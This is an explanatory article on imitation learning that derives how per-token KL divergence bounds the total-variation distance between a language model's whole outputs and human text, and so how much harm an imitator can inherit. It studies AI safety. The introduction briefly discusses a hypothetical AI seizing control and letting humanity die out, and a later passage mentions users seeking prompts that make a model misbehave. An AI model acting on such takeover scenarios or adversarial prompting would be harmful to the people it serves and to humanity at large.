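# How per-token KL divergence bounds the difference between whole outputs, and what that says about inherited harm

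## The question: when does closeness on each token make an imitator as safe as its demonstrator?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns to imitate a demonstrator from records of what the demonstrator did. The most familiar case is the first stage of training a large language model, where the demonstrator is the population of people who wrote the training text and the imitator is the model. Developers adjust the model so that it assigns higher probability to the words those people wrote.

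Some safety researchers find imitation attractive because most people rarely do serious harm with what they write, so a model that behaves almost exactly as they do should rarely do serious harm either. Cohen and Hutter (2025) apply this reasoning to human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. An AI that seized control and then let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell apart from any human. They argue that an advanced imitator will probably imitate humans too well to behave this way.

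In most of their paper, Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments that an advanced imitator would turn on humanity anyway, usually because some subroutine takes over the rest of it. Those arguments are mainly about whether training produces a good imitator. Even if it does, we still need to know how close the imitator has to be to the demonstrator, and by what measure, for its harm to stay about as rare as the demonstrator's.

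The question concerns pure imitators, but most chatbots have had further training. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learners, meaning that developers train them further by rewarding some outputs over others, with a penalty for straying from a purely predictive "base" model. The imitator here is that base model, and the effects of reward training need a separate analysis.

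### Whole outputs and harm events

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prefix (the text so far), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and repeats until a special end marker comes up. The probability of a whole output x of T tokens is then the product of the probabilities along the way:

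Q(x) = Q(x₁) × Q(x₂ | x₁) × … × Q(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1})

If the three tokens of a short reply have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, each given the ones before it, the whole reply has probability 0.02.

These products can sum to less than 1 over all finite outputs, because a model can give some probability to strings that never end. In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) construct a toy model with a two-letter alphabet in which finite strings receive only a third of the total probability and the rest goes to infinite strings. They also prove that this cannot happen with Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, so for those models Q is a proper probability distribution over whole outputs.

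Likewise, P(x) is the probability that the demonstrator would have written x in the same situation. This is an idealisation, since nobody can put the same writer in the same situation a thousand times and count the results. People might continue a given text in many ways, and the standard assumption is that the frequencies of those continuations follow some distribution.

Let A be the set of whole outputs that count as harmful. It might contain every working recipe for a nerve agent, or every sequence of forty emails that talks a pensioner out of their savings. The elements of A can also be long episodes that include other people's replies. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) similarly defines a "bad event" as any set of histories of actions and observations. The aim is that an event that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely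 with the imitator in charge. People will disagree about what belongs in A, but the mathematics only requires that the set be fixed.

P(A) is then the probability that the demonstrator causes harm, and Q(A) is the probability that the imitator does. An inherited harm bound is an upper limit on Q(A) that depends on P(A) and on some distance between P and Q. P(A) may be above zero. For example, some of the people who wrote the text on the internet are fraudsters, and a perfect imitator of the whole population would commit fraud at the same rate as the population.

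### Total variation distance

The distance that fits this purpose most directly is the total variation distance, or TV. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, a survey of ten ways to compare distributions, give it in several equivalent forms. In the first, TV is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = the maximum of |P(B) − Q(B)| over all events B = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

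It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never produce the same output. The harm event A is one of the events in that maximum, so the safety argument takes a single line:

Q(A) = P(A) + [Q(A) − P(A)] ≤ P(A) + TV(P, Q)

The inequality holds for every A at once, including harms that no one has thought of. TV alone can't give a tighter bound for an unspecified A, because the two sides are equal when A is the set of outputs that Q makes more probable than P does.

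In the second form, we draw an output X from the demonstrator's distribution P and an output Y from the imitator's distribution Q, letting the draws depend on each other so that they match as often as possible. TV is then the probability that X ≠ Y. If Y is harmful, then either X is harmful too or the two outputs differ, which gives the same bound as before: the probability that Y is harmful is at most P(A) + TV. With a TV of 0.01, one can think of the imitator as giving the demonstrator's output except for a 1% chance each time of giving a different one. The bound allows for the worst case, in which every different output is harmful.

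### KL divergence in two directions

TV would settle the matter if training reduced it. Standard training reduces a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is an average log-ratio of probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

With the natural logarithm, KL divergence is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. We can interpret the divergence as evidence about who wrote a text. Someone reads a text without knowing whether the demonstrator or the imitator wrote it. If the demonstrator did, the text shifts the reader's log-odds towards the demonstrator by KL(P‖Q) on average.

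KL is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It has no upper limit, and the order of its arguments matters. Forward KL, KL(P‖Q), averages over the demonstrator's outputs, while reverse KL, KL(Q‖P), averages over the imitator's. A single-token example helps distinguish the quantities. An email reply begins "I'll get back to you", and the next word can only be one of three.

| Next word | P (demonstrator) | Q (imitator) | P ln(P/Q) | Q ln(Q/P) |
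|---|---|---|---|---|
| tomorrow | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10791 | −0.09249 |
| soon | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.04463 | 0.05579 |
| never | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.04055 | 0.06082 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.02273 | 0.02412 |

Forward KL is about 0.0227 nats and reverse KL about 0.0241 nats. TV is half of 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05, which is 0.1. In the joint draw, the demonstrator and imitator write the same word 90% of the time. In the other 10%, the demonstrator writes "tomorrow" and the imitator writes "soon" or "never" with equal probability.

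Suppose the harmful output is the rude reply, "never". The demonstrator gives it with probability 0.10, the bound allows the imitator up to 0.20, and the imitator's actual probability is 0.15. If "soon" is also harmful, because the sender needed a date, then P(A) is 0.30 and Q(A) is 0.40, which is exactly the most the bound allows.

The two directions of KL are nearly equal in this table because P and Q differ only slightly in proportion on every option. They differ greatly when one party does something that the other never does. For example, if the demonstrator gave the word "never" zero probability, the distributions might be P = (0.7, 0.3, 0) and Q = (0.7, 0.299, 0.001). Forward KL would be only about 0.001 nats, but reverse KL would be infinite because the imitator sometimes produces a word that the demonstrator never does.

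The reverse KL matters for safety because the worry is that the imitator might do what the demonstrator would not. But imitation training reduces the forward KL, and Cohen and colleagues warn that a small forward KL is typically all one can expect from it. A claim that the KL is small is therefore incomplete unless it gives the direction.

### What the training loss reveals

The number that developers watch during training is the cross-entropy loss: the average of −ln Q(next token | prefix) over the tokens that people actually wrote. In the email example it would settle, over many replies, at 0.8245 nats. The demonstrator's own entropy, which is the loss that a perfect imitator would still incur because people do not always write the same word, is 0.8018. The difference is 0.0227, the forward KL from the table. This is an identity and holds in general:

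cross-entropy loss = entropy of P + KL(P‖Q)

Training changes Q but not P, so any reduction in the expected loss reduces the forward KL, also called the excess cross-entropy, by the same amount. The per-token KL, ε, is this forward KL averaged over positions and over the prefixes that the demonstrator writes.

Arora and Goyal (2023) point out in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that the entropy term for real text is unknown and cannot be determined from the corpus alone. A corpus normally contains only one continuation for each prefix. When the model gives that continuation a low probability, we cannot tell from the corpus whether the model was wrong or the writer made an unusual choice.

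Existing measurements give only an upper bound on the entropy. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) ran Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, over 925 Reddit stories and found a cross-entropy of 2.56 nats per token. The true entropy could be anywhere from zero to that figure, so the measurement alone allows any ε from 0 to 2.56. The result agrees with Claude Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character, which he got by asking people to guess the next letter of a text, but the agreement is too rough to help here. At three or four characters per token, an error of a tenth of a bit per character is roughly 0.24 nats per token, ten times the whole KL of the email example.

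Another way to estimate the entropy is to train larger and larger models and use the value at which the loss levels off. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues did this for images and video in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020). The method depends on the assumption that an infinitely large Transformer with unlimited data would match the distribution exactly. They could not get a meaningful estimate for language, even with results from the largest models of the day.

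Longer context has not revealed a floor either. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well four fairly small models predict the next character as the preceding text grows. On web text the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, though on poetry it seemed to approach a plateau. Their curves are consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character shrinks towards zero as texts get longer.

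One could instead ask many people to continue the same prefix. The Provo Corpus does this on a small scale, with about 40 guesses at the next word for each of 2,687 prefixes. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, drew 40 words from a model for each of their test prefixes and computed the TV between the human answers and the model's. The average was 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.81 for an instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B. Both models are small and old, so the figures are no guide to current systems. A bigger problem for the method is that two halves of the human answers differed from each other by 0.44. Forty answers are too few to estimate a distribution over thousands of possible words, so a large part of any such figure is sampling noise.

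Developers can measure the difference in forward KL between two models well. On the same text the entropy cancels, so if one model's loss is 0.05 nats per token lower than another's, its forward KL is also 0.05 lower, up to sampling error. Developers can therefore tell which imitator is closer, but not how close either one is. Anyone who gives a value of ε for human text is assuming it or inferring it indirectly.

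Even if someone did know ε and it was tiny, it would still be an average over single tokens. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a physics paper that uses the same next-token training, notes that dividing the loss by the length of the sequence is standard practice because sequences differ in length. This makes losses comparable, but it also hides the length. An ε of 0.0227 looks the same for a ten-word email as for a month of correspondence.

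Harm does not divide up in this way. In the forty emails to the pensioner, almost every token is an ordinary word that an honest correspondent might have written at that point, and the sequence belongs to A because of where it leads. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda draw the same distinction for agents, saying that the purpose of imitation is for events to unfold as they would have with the demonstrator in charge, even though imitation is easiest to describe as producing actions like the demonstrator's. The bound Q(A) ≤ P(A) + TV needs the distance between whole outputs, but training supplies a small average divergence on each token, and these divergences add up along the sequence. The problem is how much a small ε still guarantees about whole outputs when T is in the thousands.

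## Why per-token KL adds up exactly over a sequence

The KL divergence between P and Q over whole outputs is exactly the sum of the expected KL divergences on the individual tokens. This is the chain rule for KL divergence, and it holds however strongly later tokens depend on earlier ones.

To derive it, we write P(x) and Q(x) as products over tokens and take the logarithm of their ratio, which turns the product into a sum. With x_{<t} for the prefix before token t:

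ln [P(x) / Q(x)] = Σ_t ln [P(x_t | x_{<t}) / Q(x_t | x_{<t})]

Now we average both sides over the demonstrator's outputs. The left side becomes KL(P‖Q) by definition. On the right, the term for token t depends only on the first t tokens, so everything after them drops out of its average. We can take what remains in two stages. Averaging over x_t for a fixed prefix gives the KL between the two next-token distributions at that prefix, and then we average over prefixes:

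KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t E_{x_{<t} ~ P} [ KL( P(· | x_{<t}) ‖ Q(· | x_{<t}) ) ]

The symbol E_{x_{<t} ~ P} stands for the average over prefixes that the demonstrator writes. If the T terms average ε, the sequence-level KL is K = Tε.

By the same calculation, the per-token cross-entropy losses for an output x add up to −ln Q(x). Training a model one token at a time therefore also fits its distribution over whole outputs, reducing K as well as ε. For this reason, Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, treat sequence-level KL as the real objective of next-token training.

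*VeriCache* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured such a sum between two versions of one model. A language model stores intermediate results for the text so far in a "KV cache", and compressing this cache saves memory but slightly changes the next-token probabilities. P was the model with its full cache, and Q was the same model with its cache compressed fourfold. The KL was about 0.023 nats per token, almost the same as in the email example. The total grew roughly in proportion to length and reached about 6 nats after 250 tokens. An output with a log-ratio of 6 is about 400 times less likely under the compressed version than under the full one.

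### Each direction has its own prefixes

The prefixes in the chain rule come from the first argument of the divergence. If we swap P and Q, we get

KL(Q‖P) = Σ_t E_{x_{<t} ~ Q} [ KL( Q(· | x_{<t}) ‖ P(· | x_{<t}) ) ]

We therefore measure forward KL on text that the demonstrator wrote and reverse KL on the imitator's own samples.

A second token in the email example shows the effect. After "tomorrow" and "soon", the demonstrator and the imitator always write a full stop. After "never", the demonstrator writes "sorry" with probability 0.8 and the imitator does so with probability 0.2. Otherwise, each writes a full stop.

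| Whole reply | P | Q | P ln(P/Q) | Q ln(Q/P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tomorrow. | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10791 | −0.09249 |
| soon. | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.04463 | 0.05579 |
| never sorry | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.07847 | −0.02942 |
| never. | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.03584 | 0.21501 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.10591 | 0.14888 |

The chain rule gives the same totals. After "never", the KL between the two second-token distributions is 0.8318 nats in either direction, because 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8 mirror each other. The demonstrator writes "never" with probability 0.10 and the imitator with probability 0.15, so:

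forward KL = 0.0227 + 0.10 × 0.8318 = 0.1059

reverse KL = 0.0241 + 0.15 × 0.8318 = 0.1489

If the demonstrator wrote "never" once in a million replies and the imitator wrote it 15% of the time, the second token would add less than a millionth of a nat to the forward KL but still add 0.125 nats to the reverse KL.

Estimating KL(P‖Q) requires sampling from P. The simplest method averages ln [P(x)/Q(x)] over whole sampled strings. This is correct on average, but it is noisy and can give a negative estimate even though KL is never negative. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, improve on it with the chain rule. They still sample strings from P, but at each prefix they compute the next-token KL exactly, over the whole vocabulary, and add up the results. They prove that this estimate is also correct on average and never has higher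 variance than the simple one. In their test comparing GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning towards positive film reviews, it was the most stable of the methods they tried.

Both methods require the probabilities that the human writer and the imitator each assign to an output, and we don't have these for human writers. For the forward KL, we lack only the entropy of P, the human distribution. For the reverse KL, we would need the probability that a person would write each of the imitator's outputs, including strange ones that no person has ever written.

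Results on one party's prefixes carry over to the other's only under extra assumptions. Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model, and *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) bounds how much the student's loss changes when it moves from the teacher's prefixes to its own. The proof requires the teacher's prefixes to cover those that the student reaches, which is reasonable when developers keep the two models close. Human text may not cover the prefixes that an imitator reaches, and if people never write a certain prefix, a corpus of any size contains no evidence about how the imitator would continue it.

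Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* when they tried to limit the reverse KL between an altered model and the original. They add vectors to the model's internal activations just before the output layer. Changing an early token also changes which prefixes come later, so the gradient of the KL has an extra term for these indirect effects. They drop that term and use prefixes from the original model. For outputs of a fixed length, they prove that the resulting error shrinks with the square of the size of the added vectors, which supports the approximation only when the vectors are small.

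### Why drift needs no further correction

The imitator is trained to continue text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text. One odd token can produce a prefix unlike anything in the training data, and the next token may be even odder. Researchers call this exposure bias. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) compares it to a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues, who showed that an imitator's errors can grow with the square of the episode's length. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) also argues that the mismatch makes error bounds grow faster than linearly. Forward KL has no terms for prefixes that only the imitator writes, so one might expect it to miss this problem.

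Pinsker's inequality bounds TV(P, Q) in terms of the forward KL over whole outputs, so if the KL is small, TV is small too. TV is symmetric in P and Q, and it bounds the difference between their probabilities for every event, including events made up entirely of outputs that only the imitator would produce. A small forward KL therefore also limits the probability of harm from those outputs.

Suppose we draw the demonstrator's and imitator's outputs jointly, one token at a time, so that their tokens match as often as possible. Until the first mismatch, both outputs share a prefix written by the demonstrator, and the forward KL covers it because it averages over the demonstrator's prefixes. After the mismatch, the imitator's text can differ from the demonstrator's by any amount without worsening the bound, because the bound already allows for every mismatched output being harmful.

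Ross and colleagues got a bound that grows with T² because they were adding up losses over an episode. If the chance of a mistake at each of T steps is at most μ, the chance of any mistake is at most Tμ. If every later step can add a loss of up to 1, a mistake can lead to a total loss of up to T, and the product is T²μ. A bound on Q(A) doesn't have the second factor of T, because an output either belongs to A or does not. That factor returns when the harm grows with the number of bad steps, as with a trading agent that loses money every hour until someone stops it.

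This is consistent with exposure bias, which Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, describe as a widely observed phenomenon in which small inaccuracies compound and long outputs get worse. The factor T in K = Tε already expresses this compounding. The argument also requires the true forward KL, averaged over everything the demonstrator might write, and a low loss on a finite training set does not establish that this KL is low.

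*DistillLens* (2026) measures drift directly. It adds up the forward per-token KL on prefixes from the student, subtracts the total expected on the teacher's prefixes, and attributes the excess to drift. In the email example, the total on the student's prefixes is 0.0227 + 0.15 × 0.8318 = 0.1475 nats, and the excess is 0.0416. The 0.1475 is neither the forward nor the reverse KL over whole replies, because it combines the student's prefixes with the teacher's next tokens. The metric is useful for finding where a student goes wrong, but adding the excess to K would count the same departure twice.

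### A small average can hide a large difference

K depends only on the sum of the per-token terms. It is 1 nat if a thousand tokens contribute 0.001 nats each, or if one token contributes 1 nat and the other 999 contribute nothing. If the per-token KL is at most δ at every prefix, K is at most Tδ for a sequence of T tokens. But a small K does not imply a small per-token KL at every prefix. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose one context occurs with probability p under P, the KL there is 1 nat, and the two distributions agree everywhere else. Then K is exactly p, so it goes to zero as p does, while the maximum per-token KL stays at 1 nat.

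One nat is a substantial difference. If the demonstrator chooses evenly between two replies in some context, a KL of 1 nat there means the imitator gives one of them only about 3.5% of the time. But if that context comes up once in a million outputs, it adds only 0.000001 nats to K.

Rare contexts should count for little in the inherited harm bound, because a context that almost never comes up adds almost nothing to the probability of harm. But the average can mislead when the imitator receives different prompts from the ones we averaged over. Suppose a request for help with a poison comes up once in a million documents but in one of every thousand conversations with a chatbot. Its contribution to K is then a thousand times larger in the conversations. An ε measured on general web text is therefore weak evidence about a deployment in which users choose the prompts, and even weaker when some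 users are looking for prompts that make the model misbehave. Li and colleagues need a limit on the maximum per-token KL for their guarantees about reinforcement learning, so they discard any training sequence in which a single token's KL exceeds a threshold.

### Stop tokens, other people's replies and copies

Real outputs vary in length. In *Latent Memory Palace*, a paper on robot control, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive the chain rule for sequences that end at a stop token. They pad each finished sequence with null tokens, to which both distributions give probability 1, so each null token adds ln 1 = 0 to the sum. The term for position t is therefore weighted by the probability that the output is still running at t. The proof assumes that the total KL is finite and that both distributions produce finite outputs with probability 1, which Du and colleagues established for Transformers.

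The weights add up to the expected length, so if the average KL among outputs still running is ε at every position, K = ε × E[length]. The formula also holds when the KL varies by position, as long as ε is averaged over all tokens pooled together. If half of all replies have 10 tokens and half have 1,990, the expected length is 1,000, and an ε of 0.001 gives K = 1. Averaging within each reply and then across replies would give the short replies too much weight.

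The expected length, like the prefixes, comes from the distribution in the KL's first argument. Suppose the demonstrator and imitator differ only in when they stop. At each token, the demonstrator stops with probability 0.01 and the imitator with probability 0.001, so their outputs average 100 and 1,000 tokens. The forward KL, which puts the demonstrator first, is 0.0141 nats per token and 1.41 nats in total. The reverse KL is smaller per token, at 0.00674 nats, but larger in total, at 6.74 nats, because it adds up over an average of 1,000 tokens.

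Agents also read text they did not write, such as web pages, error messages and replies from other people. Rohatgi and colleagues model this with an environment that responds to each action with fixed probabilities that are the same whoever is acting. The probability of an episode is then a product of the agent's factors and the environment's factors. The environment's factors are the same in P(x) and Q(x), so they cancel in the ratio and add nothing to K. A prompt that comes from the same source for both parties cancels too. An agent that reads a 10,000-line log and writes a 20-token command therefore adds 20 terms to the sum, although the log affects which histories we average over.

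The cancellation fails if the environment responds differently to the two parties after identical text. For example, a customer who knows they are writing to an AI may answer more rudely or reveal more, and a reply that arrives in one second may get a different response from one that arrives the next morning. The sum must then include the KL between the two distributions of reactions.

The KLs of independent episodes also add. If we put n episodes end to end and treat them as one long output, the chain rule gives a total of nK, because no episode depends on earlier ones. The same holds for n copies of a model running at the same time. The copies have the same weights, but their outputs are still independent draws from Q if each copy uses its own random numbers and its own task. If the copies exchange messages or share a memory, we can treat their combined output as one long episode. The terms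 still add up over all the tokens, but the prefixes now include what the other copies have written.

### Total variation and Hellinger distance do not add up exactly

Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, attribute practitioners' preference for KL largely to the chain rule, which TV lacks. In the email example, TV is 0.1 on the first token. On the second it is 0.6 after "never" and zero otherwise, averaging 0.06 over the demonstrator's prefixes. These add up to 0.16, but the TV between whole replies is 0.15, because the imitator writes "never" too often and then adds "sorry" too rarely, and these errors partly cancel for the reply "never sorry". A sum of this kind, known as the coupling bound, is always an upper limit on the TV between whole outputs.

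Price and colleagues can still estimate TV between two language models by sampling whole sequences and multiplying each model's token probabilities to get the exact ratio of P(x) to Q(x). The number of queries grows in proportion to the sequence length and to the inverse square of the allowed error.

They also point out a weakness of KL. Many systems sample only from the k most probable tokens, and Qwen's developers recommend k = 20 for their open model. If people sometimes write a word that this rule excludes, Q gives it probability zero and the forward KL is infinite, even if such words are so rare that TV hardly changes. The finite KL that we infer from a training loss is for the model before truncation, so it does not apply to the system people use.

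Squared Hellinger distance falls between KL and TV in this respect. It is defined as

H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

and runs from 0 to 2. Its square root, H, also limits inherited harm. As Rohatgi and colleagues note, the imitator's expected score on any scale from 0 to 1 is at most H below the demonstrator's. If we give harmless outputs a score of 1 and harmful ones a score of 0, this becomes Q(A) ≤ P(A) + H.

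In the email example, H² for whole replies is 0.0607. The per-token values, averaged over the demonstrator's prefixes, add up to 0.0517, so this time the sum is too small. The whole-reply value is never more than 7 times the sum. *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (2024) proves this by moving from P to Q in stages, through hybrid distributions that take some tokens from P and the others from Q. *Instance-Optimal Uniformity Testing and Tracking* (2025) uses the same inequality and calls it "surprisingly non-obvious".

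In the other direction, the factor depends on length. A lemma in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) implies that the expected H² on any one token is at most four times the H² between whole outputs, so the sum over T tokens is at most 4T times the whole-output value.

This dependence on length is real. Suppose both parties enter a certain context with probability 0.001, write 1,000 more tokens inside it, and behave identically outside it. Inside it, the demonstrator always writes the same text, while the imitator gives each token of that text a probability of 1/e, about 0.37.

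| Measure | Sum over tokens | Whole outputs |
|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | 1 | 1 |
| TV | 0.632 | 0.001 |
| H² | 0.787 | 0.002 |

The imitator's output almost certainly differs from the demonstrator's within a few tokens of entering the context. TV and H² reach their maximum values in that context, and further mismatches cannot raise them. KL has no maximum, so each of the 1,000 tokens adds as much as the first. K therefore reaches one nat even though the two outputs differ only one time in a thousand.

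## From total KL to total variation: Pinsker's inequality and its alternatives

A large K does not imply a large TV, as the rare-context example shows, but a small K always implies a small TV. Pinsker's inequality states how small:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(K/2)

K is in nats here. Computer scientists often measure KL in bits, so Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) write the bound as √(K ln 2 / 2) in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*. Using a figure in bits in the formula for nats makes the bound about 20% too high.

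TV is symmetric, so Pinsker's inequality also holds for the reverse KL, and we can use whichever direction is smaller. In the three-option email example, where the true TV is 0.1, the forward KL of 0.0227 gives a bound of 0.107 and the reverse KL of 0.0241 gives 0.110.

Combined with the one-line safety argument, this gives an inherited harm bound that depends on the quantity that training reduces:

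Q(A) ≤ P(A) + √(K/2)

To guarantee that the imitator adds at most one percentage point to the probability of harm, K has to be 0.0002 nats or less for the whole output. Halving that limit requires a K four times smaller, because the bound scales with the square root of K.

### The proof

The proof reduces the problem to a single yes-or-no question about the output, and then solves that case with calculus.

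Let B be the set of outputs that P makes more probable than Q does. Write p for P(B) and q for Q(B), so that p − q is the TV. A reader who learns only whether the output is in B has no more evidence about who wrote it than someone who reads all of it, so the KL between the two yes-or-no distributions is at most K. This is a case of the data processing inequality, which states that merging outcomes never raises KL. In the email example, B contains only "tomorrow". Merging "soon" and "never" leaves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for the demonstrator and 0.6 and 0.4 for the imitator. The KL falls from 0.02273 to 0.02160, while the TV stays at 0.1.

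It remains to show that the KL between two yes-or-no distributions is at least 2(p − q)². Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives an argument that he calls "nearly magical". Hold p fixed and let the other probability, x, move from p down to q. The KL starts at zero, and its slope with respect to x is

(x − p) / [x(1 − x)]

x(1 − x) is at most 1/4, so the slope is at least 4 times the distance from p. Adding up this minimum slope from distance 0 to distance p − q gives 2(p − q)². Therefore K ≥ 2·TV², which is Pinsker's inequality rearranged. In the email example, the chain of inequalities is 0.02273 ≥ 0.02160 ≥ 0.02.

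No constant larger than 2 would work for all distributions. If P is a fair coin and Q lands heads 51% of the time, the TV is 0.01 and Pinsker's bound is 0.010001.

The calculus step loses more when x is close to 0 or 1, because x(1 − x) is then far below 1/4. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) presents a sharper version, due to Ordentlich and Weinberger, that replaces the 2 with a factor that depends on q, the imitator's probability of the event. The factor is 2 when q is 0.5 and about 4.7 when q is 0.01, which lowers the bound by about a third. When the event is harm, q is the unknown we are trying to limit, so the worst case still has a factor of 2.

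### Who proved it

According to Rioul (2024), in *L'héritage de Marco Schützenberger en statistiques et théorie de l'information*, Mark Pinsker never stated the inequality named after him. Pinsker's 1960 book contains two results that together give TV ≤ K + 10√K. In 2014 Verdú used this to derive a bound of the familiar form, TV ≤ √(102K), which reaches 1 when K is about 0.01, compared with K = 2 for the modern version.

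Other mathematicians closed this gap in the 1960s. In 1966, McKean published TV ≤ √(eK), a bound that reaches 1 at K = 0.37. Csiszár mentioned the best constant the same year but proved only a weaker one. He proved the best one in 1967. Kullback also published a derivation in 1967, and Kemperman published another in 1968.

All of them were late. Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, a French physician and mathematician, had the best constant in a doctoral thesis of 1953, along with a correction term:

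K ≥ 2·TV² + (4/9)·TV⁴

Schützenberger treated only the case of two outcomes, but the reduction to a yes-or-no question extends his result to any P and Q. Kullback's 1967 version drew on the thesis and had 4/3 in place of 4/9, an error that Vajda pointed out in 1970. Rioul's longer account, *A historical perspective on Schützenberger-Pinsker inequalities*, reviews more than a dozen such contributions. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) differs from it in crediting Pinsker with the sharp form.

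The correction term makes little difference to the safety argument. With it, the bound reaches 1 at K = 2.44 instead of 2.

### Add first, then take the square root

There are two ways to get from an average per-token KL of ε to a bound on the TV between outputs of T tokens. One is to add up the KLs with the chain rule and apply Pinsker's inequality once, to the total. The other is to apply Pinsker's inequality to each token and add up the resulting TVs. (Per-token TVs do add up to a valid bound, as shown below.)

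| Order | Bound on TV | ε = 0.0001, T = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Add, then Pinsker | √(Tε/2) | 0.45 |
| Pinsker, then add | T√(ε/2) | 29 |

The second result is larger by a factor of √T, which is 64 here. The square root of a small number is much larger than the number itself, and the second method takes such a square root 4,096 times.

The second method, adding up per-token TVs, can give a useless bound even when two outputs are hard to tell apart. Suppose the demonstrator's output is 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and the imitator's is 1,000 tosses of the 51% coin. The TV on each toss is 0.01, so the sum is 10, which is useless because TV can't exceed 1. The total KL is 0.2 nats, so Pinsker's inequality gives 0.32. The second coin produces 10 more heads on average, but the number of heads in a run typically differs from its average by about 16, so a single run is weak evidence about which coin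 produced it. The sum of per-token TVs counts every toss where the two sequences might differ, even though random variation hides most of these differences.

If we know only the average KL at each position, adding the KLs before applying Pinsker's inequality never gives a worse bound than adding afterwards, because √a + √b is at least √(a + b). With more detailed information, applying the inequality first can give a tighter bound. Suppose the two distributions differ only in one context, which comes up once in a thousand outputs, and the KL there is 1 nat. Pinsker's inequality bounds the TV in that context by 0.71, and weighting this by the context's probability gives 0.0007. Adding first gives K = 0.001 and a bound of 0.022, about 30 times higher. The training loss doesn't contain the KL for each context because it averages over them.

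### The coupling bound

To show that per-token TVs add up to a valid bound, we can turn Q into P by replacing one token's distribution at a time. Suppose the demonstrator writes the first t tokens of an output and the imitator writes the rest. At t = 0 the imitator writes everything and the distribution is Q. At t = T it is P. Going from t − 1 to t changes only who writes token t: the demonstrator writes everything before it in both cases, and the imitator writes everything after it. The TV between these two distributions is therefore the TV on token t alone, averaged over the demonstrator's prefixes. The distance from Q to P is at most the sum of the steps:

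TV(P, Q) ≤ Σ_t E_{x_{<t} ~ P} [ TV( P(· | x_{<t}), Q(· | x_{<t}) ) ]

We can also swap P and Q and average over the imitator's prefixes. For the two-token email replies, this raises the sum from 0.16 to 0.19. *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the average of the two sums as a loss for training small models to imitate larger ones. When turning data records into text, the small models scored slightly higher with this loss than with forward KL (46.95 against 46.24 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts).

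A small refinement keeps the bound below 1. *SimpleMark* (2026), a paper on watermarks that mark text as machine-written, bounds the sequence-level TV by

1 − (1 − τ₁)(1 − τ₂) … (1 − τ_T)

where τ_t is a limit on the TV at token t. For 100 tokens with a TV of 0.01 each, this gives 0.63, whereas the plain sum gives 1. The paper's proof assumes that the tokens are independent once the watermark's message and side information are fixed. The formula also holds for dependent tokens if τ_t is a limit at every prefix, because two outputs that have matched so far then match at the next token with probability at least 1 − τ_t.

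The coupling bound is better than Pinsker's inequality when the imitator nearly omits something rare. Suppose that at each position the demonstrator writes a certain token with probability 0.0001, and the imitator writes it with a probability e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times smaller. All the other tokens keep their relative proportions. The large log-ratio makes the per-token KL about 0.0009 nats, but the per-token TV can't be more than 0.0001, the whole probability of the token. For outputs of 1,000 tokens, we get:

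| Method | Bound on TV |
|---|---|
| Pinsker, forward KL | 0.67 |
| Pinsker, reverse KL | 0.22 |
| Coupling | 0.10 |

The true TV is about 0.095, the probability that the demonstrator writes the token at least once. If the token is harmful, the imitator is safer than the demonstrator, yet the forward KL gives the most alarming figure of the three.

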